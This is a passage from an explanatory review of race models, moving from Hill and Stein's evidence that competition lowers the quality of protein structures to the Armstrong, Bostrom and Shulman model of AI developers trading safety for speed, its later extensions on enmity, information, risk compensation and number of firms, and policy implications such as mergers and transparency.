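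The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein compared proteins of similar size. Larger proteins are usually harder to work on, so this suggests that difficulty doesn't explain most of the gap. Nor does the gap seem to arise only because careless scientists are drawn to famous problems. Among structures from the same research leader, the high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

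The most informative comparison is with structural genomics groups, which aim to map as wide a range of proteins as possible and care less about being first. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 percent for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins were harder to map for some hidden reason, these groups should struggle with them too.

Structural genomics groups and ordinary laboratories produced work of similar quality on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, quality fell in both, but much faster in the ordinary laboratories. The structural genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while the ordinary laboratories spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute these differences to competition, which by their measure shortens work on high-potential structures by over four months and lowers their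 quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

They regard 0.4 as a cautious estimate because the structural genomics groups may feel some competition too. However, the comparison holds only if hidden difficulty rises with potential at the same rate in both kinds of laboratory. If the structural genomics groups avoided the hardest of the important proteins, the estimate would be too high.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other species. Scientists have medical reasons to prefer human structures, which were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein estimate that the extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Human proteins are no more complex, judging by size, but they could be harder to work with in other ways.

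Structures that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not measurably lower, which seems to contradict the theory. Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to their perceived risk of being beaten, and most don't know whether they have a rival. Scientists who were beaten unexpectedly had no reason to hurry, and some who had no rival may have hurried because they feared one. This explanation fits the secrecy in both models, but it leaves the case for an effect on quality resting on the indirect comparisons and the survey experiment described earlier.

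In that experiment, 309 structural biologists answered questions about imaginary projects. Those who read that their project would probably appear in a leading journal estimated a 72 percent chance of having a rival, compared with 57 percent among those who read that it would probably appear in a mid-ranking journal. The expected time to finish was 11 months instead of 17 among those who read that a rival was very likely, but their score for planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower.

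So the scientists surveyed planned to save a third of the time while dropping few of the checks. They may have intended to work harder, as firms do in the patent models, or to do the same checks less thoroughly, which the survey could not detect. Hill and Stein then extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and collected 8,237 responses in all. Competition made scientists plan to finish sooner in every field and lowered the quality score in nearly all of them. But Hill and Stein had contacted almost 100,000 researchers, and those who worry about competition may have been more likely to answer.

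### What haste costs, and what it gains

A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but drug design usually requires a better one. Hill and Stein cite two rules of thumb, a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or lower and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. About 35 percent of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss the resolution threshold, and about 45 percent miss the R-free threshold. Structures that meet the thresholds are linked to more drugs, although this may be partly because companies produce better structures of the proteins they already want to target.

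Later scientists restore most of the lost quality. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best version that anyone eventually submitted, the loss shrank by about three quarters. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1.

Whether rushing is wasteful depends largely on how easily others can build on the first result. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. If fear of a rival had made him publish a year earlier with half the species, somebody could have added the rest without repeating his work. A protein structure, however, usually has to be redone from scratch. In their illustration, a scientist could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in one year but stops at 3.0 after six months. The next scientist needs a full year to reach 2.5, so together they spend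 a year and a half on work the first could have finished in a year.

Hill and Stein count such repeats to estimate that racing has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. Scientists submitted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on how a repeat is defined, and they assume each cost between 80,000 and 160,000 dollars. With Hill and Stein's preferred figure of 120,000 dollars, the total is 2.3 to 6.6 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about 3 billion.

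The lower part of the range is more convincing. The largest count includes every repeat, but excluding those from simultaneous races, only about 20,400 improved on the earlier structure. At $120,000 each, these cost about $2.5 billion. Scientists might have done some of them even without racing, since methods improve and old proteins are revisited for new reasons. However, the estimate leaves out the harm from working with poor structures for years, such as delayed drugs.

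It also leaves out the benefit of getting the first version sooner. In the worked example with a winner-take-all prize, users get a result of quality 0.65 after 1.04 years instead of one of quality 0.95 after 3.04 years. If a result's yearly benefit is proportional to its quality, the careful version would need about four years after its release to make up for the two years of benefit users would already have had from the hasty one. If somebody improves the hasty version before then, its users are better off overall, ignoring discounting and the cost of doing the work twice.

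In structural biology, haste saves much less time, about four months by Hill and Stein's estimate, and improvement takes about three years. Haste therefore seems not to be worthwhile for most proteins, though it could be for one that is urgently needed, such as the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19.

### Second place pays more than scientists think

In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured what scientists lose when a rival publishes first. They found 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank between 1999 and 2017. In each race, two or more teams had separately submitted the same structure before any could see another's. About 5 percent of all projects were in a race. The winners were hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation, so the difference in outcomes probably reflects which team finished first, not how good the teams were.

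The losers did fairly well. They were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, and although they received 21 percent fewer citations, they still got 44 percent of the two papers' combined total. Most of the citation gap came from appearing in less prestigious journals. Among papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was only about 4 percent.

Reputation mattered at least as much as finishing first. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of their combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than its rival. By this measure, losing reduced the little-known laboratory's share by 11 percentage points, from 46 to 35 percent.

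In the worked example, a consolation share of 79 percent removes most of the pressure to publish early. Yet Hill and Stein find that competition noticeably lowers quality. One possible reason is that citations to a single paper understate how much losing a race hurts a scientist. Scientists who had lost a race received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work (34 percent fewer for those early in their careers), and five years later they were about 6 percent less likely to be submitting structures.

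These figures also cover only teams that had finished their work when the rival published. Teams that lost earlier, after the X-ray experiment but before submitting a structure, took 1.4 years longer to submit than teams that lost late. They often used the time to add structures or study what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost credit.

Scientists also overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists about a hypothetical paper that was ready for submission.

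| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27 percent | 3 percent |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67 percent | 85 percent |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59 percent | 21 percent |

Scientists decide when to publish based on how much they expect to lose if a rival publishes first. If the scientist in the worked example believes that second place keeps only 41 percent of the reward, she stops after 1.63 years instead of 2.55, and quality falls from 0.92 to 0.80. Overestimating the chance of a rival would make her stop even sooner. A race that is far from winner-take-all can therefore produce hasty work if scientists believe the loser gets very little. Hill and Stein did not test whether scientists with more accurate beliefs work more carefully, but they suggest that better information might ease some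 of the worry.

### Taking the pressure off

Structural biologists once had an informal custom that ended races early. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually let her work out the structure without competing. This arrangement is ideal in Hill and Stein's model. Having several teams makes it more likely that one will succeed in starting the project, but once one has, a second team only adds pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret.

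Such a rule also moves the race to an earlier stage. Scientists would hurry to grow a crystal, and a poor crystal limits how good the final structure can be. The rule should work best where starting a project depends on luck and its quality depends on steady effort.

Another approach is to reward second place more. The journals *eLife* and *PLOS Biology* have promised not to penalise a paper because a rival recently published the same result. This could help considerably, since most of the citation loss from being scooped comes from the choice of journal. In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Levy (2025) likewise argue that policymakers should deal with winner-take-all rewards before they regulate openness. They find that when competition is severe, requiring scientists to disclose negative results can make things worse for a planner who mainly wants to avoid unprofitable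 investments.

Smaller rewards for winning would also give scientists less reason to work hard. Hill and Stein do not claim to know how much competition is best for science. They measured how competition affects the care scientists take, but not how many discoveries would have come later, or never, without competition.

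## Trading safety for speed: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. If the winner has skimped too much, its AI may cause a disaster for everyone, whereas a hasty protein structure only wastes other scientists' time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits the 2013 paper with first formalising the "race to the bottom" towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

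### The rules of the race

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is

score = c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

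A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and 1 − e is the consolation share described earlier. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, so the race is winner-take-all.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops half its precautions beats any rival that keeps all of them. If µ is 10, most differences in capability are too large to overcome by dropping precautions.

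In the patent models, firms buy speed with money, and the worst a loser can do is spend it for nothing. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, teams can't change their capability and can gain speed only by giving up safety. A disaster also takes away the loser's consolation share, so the loser has a stake in how much safety the winner gave up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also say that a shared danger of disaster distinguishes their model of AI developers from the patent-race literature, to which Fudenberg contributed in the 1980s.

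### When no team knows how capable it is

In the model's first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Teams knew their resources, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team's falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to lower its safety too. Both end up at a safety level of 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but the winner's AI now fails half the time, so each team expects only 0.25.

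The general formula comes from comparing what a team gains and loses by lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)·s, or e·s, so the gain is ε·e·s/µ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

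s = µ / (e·n).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

### When teams know their own capability

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, because a less safe AI harms it only if it wins, and it seldom would. If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the equilibrium is

s = x / (e·n − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1.

To derive this, Armstrong and colleagues again compare gain and cost. A team with capability x wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has a chance of (x/µ)^(n−1). By lowering its safety slightly, it overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable. The two effects balance when

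e·(n − 1)·s / (1 − s′) = x,

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Trying a solution of the form s = k·x gives k = 1/(e·n − e + 1).

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If µ is 1, the stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

In this example, a team that learns it has the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 0.5, the same as when it knew nothing, and every weaker team chooses less. This is because stronger teams give up part of their advantage to be safer, which brings the scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety than before. The formulas imply that, for any number of teams and any enmity up to 1, no team becomes more careful by learning its own capability.

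### When everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team gets almost s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e)·s by letting the leader win. It has no reason to overtake once these are equal, which happens at

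s = Δ / e.

For example, if the capability gap Δ is 0.2 and enmity e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. Emery-Xu and colleagues add the second team's own safety level, (1 − e)·Δ/e, which is 0.2 here and makes its score equal to the leader's. The leader can't take more care without falling behind. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can choose total safety and still win. If the two best teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions and a disaster is certain.

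### What raises the risk

The table shows the probability of disaster according to the model's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
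| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

With two teams and public information, the average gap in capability is µ/3. If e = 1, the winner's safety equals the gap between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore averages 1/3 when µ = 1. When µ = 2, the average gap is 2/3, but safety averages only about 0.58 because a gap above 1 adds no more safety.

Risk falls as µ rises, because cutting corners on safety then makes up less for a lack of skill. Armstrong and colleagues think µ depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

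Lower enmity also reduces the risk. When e falls from 1 to 0.5 with two teams and µ = 1, the risk drops from 67 to 42 percent under public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies another approach, in which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The winner then keeps less and the losers benefit somewhat from the donations, so the promise works like a reduction in enmity.

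If companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents and promise to donate half their profits, then with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk under public information falls from 67 to 49 percent. In Bova and colleagues' main example, where e is 0.5 and µ is 2, companies that value donations this highly would gain even by promising all their profits, because the race would become completely safe. Such promises are hard to enforce, since a company that wins the race may be powerful enough to break its promise.

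More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. In the model, each extra team brings its own capability rather than taking resources from the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and they too find that more firms shift effort from safety to speed.

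### Is information dangerous?

*Racing to the precipice* argues that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a harm that comes from knowing something true.

The table supports only part of this claim. Teams that know nothing are never more dangerous than the others, but teams that know their own capability don't always become more dangerous when they also learn about their rivals. With e = 1 and µ = 1, learning about rivals makes no difference, and with e = 0.5 it reduces the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when µ and e are both low.

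Public information is more dangerous when µ is large. For example, with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is below 2. The winner therefore takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which has a 4 percent chance. Under public information, the winner takes risks whenever the gap between the teams is less than 1, however capable they both are, which has a 19 percent chance.

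Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more information when capability and enmity are low and keep more secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. Today's companies fall between the private and public cases because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, their released models are public but their internal capabilities are often private.

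### Testing the assumptions

Armstrong and colleagues cautioned in the abstract of the 2016 journal version that their results might not hold in more realistic models. Some of the results depend heavily on simplifications.

Each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. But teams that can respond to each other's cuts could also respond to restraint. The conclusion that rivals can't avoid a dangerous outcome without an agreement therefore depends on the assumption that each team chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any time, mutual restraint can last if the danger is high enough, though hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain.

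The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, with each unit of safety lowering its score by one unit. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the race would be equivalent to one with µ twice as large. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, this would reduce the risks from 50, 67 and 67 percent to 0, 33 and 42 percent. If precautions didn't slow teams down, perhaps because a reliable system is also easier to improve, there would be no race to the bottom. But the zeros in the table require teams to know how to make their AI completely safe. If the best available precautions still left a 10 percent chance of disaster, the risk could never fall below 10 percent.

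Emery-Xu and colleagues object to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, a lead only improves a team's chances, and a parameter, m, sets how decisive the lead is. Two equally capable teams with public information and an enmity of 1 take no precautions in the original model, but here they choose a safety level of 2/m, which is 0.2 if m is 10. If m is 2 or less, they choose total safety. The finding that public information is more dangerous than private information at high enmity also depends on a decisive race, but ignorance remains at least as safe as private information in their version.

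Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, but in the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses, a company that takes too many risks can lose its own winnings without destroying its rival's. At an enmity of 1, this difference doesn't affect how careful teams are, because the loser gets nothing either way. At lower enmity, teams are less careful when the disaster is shared, because the winner may destroy the loser's payoff, which makes coming second less attractive. For example, two teams that know nothing, with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, choose a safety level of 0.5 if the disaster hits both and 0.75 if it hits only the winner.

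A larger shared disaster has the opposite effect, because it makes losing to a rival less bad by comparison. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −100. Its enmity is then 0.5, since losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster. If it values the disaster at −900 instead, its enmity falls to 0.1. For two teams with µ = 1 and public information, this change lowers the risk of disaster from 42 to 10 percent.

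*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that players race however large the catastrophe is. In that model, the shared loss cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting a rival do so. It doesn't cancel out in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a team that wins by cutting corners makes a disaster more likely than letting a more careful rival win would. Neither result helps much if developers underestimate the danger, or if most of the harm would fall on people outside the race.

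In the model, nobody learns more about safety as time passes. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, all would choose the same precautions as before and the risk would not change, because only differences in capability matter. In practice, faster progress by everyone leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's illustrative calculation, a year of such research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. Greater skill therefore makes a race safer only if skilled teams use their advantage to take more precautions, and not if they finish before anyone knows which precautions work.

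## What makes an AI race more dangerous: rivals, leads and information

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, that each team decides only once, and that every extra team brings its own capability. Three later models each drop one of these assumptions. Their results differ on some practical questions, including whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

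### When it helps to know about a rival

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states for a powerful but dangerous military technology, in which luck partly determines the winner. A lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on the decisiveness of the race, m.

Suppose that both states know each other's capability and that the enmity is 1, so losing is as bad as a disaster. Let p be a state's chance of winning, q its rival's chance, and s its level of safety. If the state cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by m·p·q·ε. A win is worth s to it, so it gains m·p·q·s·ε. But it would have won anyway with probability p, and its technology is now more likely to fail, which costs it p·ε. The gain and the cost are equal when

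s = 1 / (m·q),

and the state chooses total safety if this comes to more than 1. The better the rival's chances, the fewer precautions a state takes.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety (m = 10) | Laggard's safety (m = 10) | Risk of disaster (m = 10) | Risk of disaster (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 18% | 12% |

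If the states knew only that each capability lay somewhere between 0 and 1, both would choose a safety level of 0.58 when m is 10, and the risk would be 42 percent. If they learn that they are equally capable, the risk rises to 80 percent, because each can then gain a lot from a small cut in safety. If they learn instead that their capabilities differ by 1, the risk falls to 18 percent. The leader can then be careful and still usually win, and the laggard's recklessness adds little risk because the laggard seldom wins.

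States usually know something about their own capability, so the more useful comparison is between states that know only their own capability and states that also know their rival's. How the two cases compare depends on decisiveness, m. In a known tie, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points when m is 10, but only by 1.25 points when m is 5. If a state has a capability of 0.5 and knows only that its rival takes the same precautions, the same cut adds 1.0 point when m is 10 and 0.85 when m is 5. A larger role for luck therefore reduces the incentive to cut safety much more in a known tie than when the rival's capability is unknown.

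In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 77 percent of the time. The 2013 claim that danger grows as teams learn more therefore still holds when teams learn about themselves, but it holds only in some decisive races when they learn about their rivals. If the better performer always wins, the 2013 formulas give nearly the same risk for public and private information in this case, about 49 percent.

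Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical races.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's secret nuclear weapons: low risk | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities public | The space race after Sputnik: high risk | Most states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built up its own missiles quickly. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to their 40.

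The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they are a weak test of it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile race also fits the model awkwardly, because the Air Force thought it knew that the gap was large, and in the model a state that is sure it is far behind has little reason to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union never backed up its claims, so its capabilities remained private. Building more missiles is also not the same as skipping precautions.

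Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much an extra year of effort would achieve, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is more useful early in a race, and that hype that presents progress as rapid and certain can be dangerous because it makes a race seem more decisive than it is.

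Gan also finds that decisiveness raises the risk. In his scenario of three AI companies, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Halving the contest's decisiveness lowers that probability to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the probability to 81 percent. The scenario is illustrative, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the figures themselves.

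In the basic model, only the winner's precautions matter. But several companies may test or release dangerous systems before anyone has won. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's precautions also matter, because each state then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If both states' precautions count equally, the enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half as much safety as in the basic model, and the 42 percent risk in the example above rises to 71 percent.

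### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, two states can also wait until they understand a technology better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, a simpler version it understands better, or nothing. A state at level 3 can win immediately and safely. A state scores 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity, and both states score −1 if there is a disaster.

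Suppose a laggard at level 1 is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and otherwise nothing happens. It should gamble if

e·w > (1 − e)·d.

The left side is the loss the laggard may avoid, and the right side is the extra harm from a disaster compared with losing. If w is 40 percent and d is 10 percent, the laggard gambles once e is above 0.2. If w is only 5 percent, with the same d, e has to be above 0.67. So a laggard tends to wait unless it is hostile to the leader and close enough to win with an unsafe version.

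If such a laggard catches up, the shared risk can fall. At level 2 it can deploy the same simple version with a better understanding. Suppose this lowers the chance of disaster from 10 to 2 percent per attempt, while the chance that an attempt ends the race, in success or disaster, stays at 50 percent. If both states keep deploying the simple version and learn nothing more, the race ends in disaster 4 percent of the time when both are at level 2, and 12 percent when the laggard is still at level 1. The leader may also take more risks while the laggard is at level 1, since winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster.

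With less enmity, catching up has the opposite effect. If e is 0.1, the laggard in this example waits, but two level states both deploy. A level state has an even chance of winning if both wait, so its expected loss from losing the race is only e/2. Deploying the simple version is worthwhile when e/2 times the chance that an attempt ends the race exceeds the chance of disaster, which here means when e is above 0.08. Below that, both states can wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

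Stafford and colleagues tested several of their assumptions. The results were similar when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, and when even the highest knowledge level wasn't perfectly safe. But research in the model costs nothing and always proceeds at the same pace, so a laggard cannot work harder to catch up, and a leader cannot win by getting so far ahead that its rival stops trying.

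### When safer technology leads to bolder use

If a technology becomes safer, states may deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver brakes later because the car has better brakes.

In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, e is 0.3, one state is ahead, and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in each period. If a state's most powerful version has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states wait while one is ahead. If the laggard catches up first, they deploy the simple version, which has a 5 percent chance. The whole race then has only about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster.

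Now suppose engineers reduce the danger of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent. Both states then deploy it immediately, and the overall risk of the race rises to about 16 percent. Even if the engineers reduced the danger to 6 percent, the overall risk would be about 6 percent, still higher than before they started. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium.

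Safety research encourages less additional risk-taking if competitors are already taking risks, because they have less caution to abandon. In Gan's model, safety research that produces knowledge 25 percent faster would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed. They respond by racing faster, which raises it to 66 percent and cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when it makes a technology that everyone had avoided just safe enough to use. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share such results until they have reduced the danger substantially.

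### More firms, and more money for each firm

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the risk of a disaster for everyone. They find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety.

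 The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Suppose n firms share a budget equally, and AGI would take a year on average if they spent it all on speed. A firm that spends a share z on speed has a success rate of z/n a year, and if it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability z. Success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, a disaster costs every firm 1, and the discount rate is 0.1. The value to a firm is then

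(z·(1 − z) − B) / n, divided by 0.1 + A/n,

where A is the sum of all the firms' speed shares and B is the sum of their squares. The table shows the equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing only its own share.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm has ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.71 | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.17 | 20% |
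| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 26% | −0.08 | 27% |
| 8 | 29% | −0.20 | 30% |

A firm without rivals gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner. A firm with rivals also gains by beating them to the prize, so it moves part of its budget from safety to speed. Splitting one firm into several therefore makes the industry less careful, even though its total budget stays the same.

With more than three firms, each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI, yet all of them keep racing. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the example with four firms, each expects a payoff of −0.08 when AGI arrives, but a firm that dropped out while the others carried on as before would expect −0.26.

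Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative the critical market size. In this example it is 2 + V/D, where V is the value of the prize and D is the cost of a disaster to each firm. The critical size is 2.1 firms if a disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, and 12 firms if a disaster is a tenth as bad.

Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical size they reduce the risk and above it they increase it. Below the critical size, firms want AGI to arrive, and a firm with a small budget spends a large share of it on speed to shorten a long wait. With a larger budget the wait is already short, so the firm can put a larger share into safety. Above the critical size, firms would rather AGI came later, which gives each of them some reason to go slowly. But when all of them have large budgets, AGI will arrive soon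 whatever one firm does. Holding back then delays it little, so each firm has more reason to compete for the prize.

A limit on computing power could therefore make a small industry less careful, although it would also give everyone more time. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, however, the number of firms matters more than their budgets. Multiplying the budget by ten lowers the risk by only two percentage points when there are two firms, and raises it by about one point when there are four.

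Gan also finds that more companies make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In his model, each company keeps its own computing power when another joins, so the industry's total computing power grows. The probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If every new company also adds its own danger, each may do less research as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

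### Mergers, transparency and narrow leads

These models support different policies partly because they describe different changes. "Transparency", for example, can mean telling rivals how capable a system is or telling them how to build it.

| Change | When it lowers the risk | When it raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two competitors merge | Fewer firms fight over the prize (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues; Gan) | The merger leaves a hostile rival behind but still able to win by gambling (an implication of *Safety Not Guaranteed*) |
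| Rivals learn how capable each other's systems are | The race depends heavily on luck, or the rivals turn out to be far apart (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | The race is decisive and the rivals turn out to be close (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |
| Rivals share their technical findings | Everyone publishes everything at once (Gan), or a hostile laggard no longer needs to gamble (*Safety Not Guaranteed*) | A laggard that had no chance now has one (*Safety Not Guaranteed*) |
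| A laggard narrows the lead | It would otherwise have deployed something unsafe (*Safety Not Guaranteed*) | Both sides can now win by cutting a few more corners (Emery-Xu and colleagues) |

The case for mergers comes from models in which the firms are alike, but real firms differ, so it matters which ones merge. If the leader buys a weak competitor, the race has one fewer competitor, but a remaining laggard may fall further behind and become more willing to take risks. In the version of the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model with three states, a race with two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with one leader and two laggards.

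Gan's result is the most optimistic about sharing. If every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each company's research makes every company's systems more dangerous, including its own. The companies then slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, they would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what they published. Stafford and colleagues add that a state with a temporary lead may use it sooner if it expects to lose its secrets.

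The models disagree most about narrow leads, because catching up means something different in each. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a more capable laggard performs better, but its technology is no safer at a given level of precaution. A company that catches up by buying more chips resembles this laggard. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard catches up by understanding the technology better, as a company might by learning why its systems fail, and this also makes the simple version safer to use.

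## Whether rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined. "I think so," he said. On a separate panel, Hassabis suggested a slightly slower pace, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, saying "I would prefer that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports both statements and Amodei's warning that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

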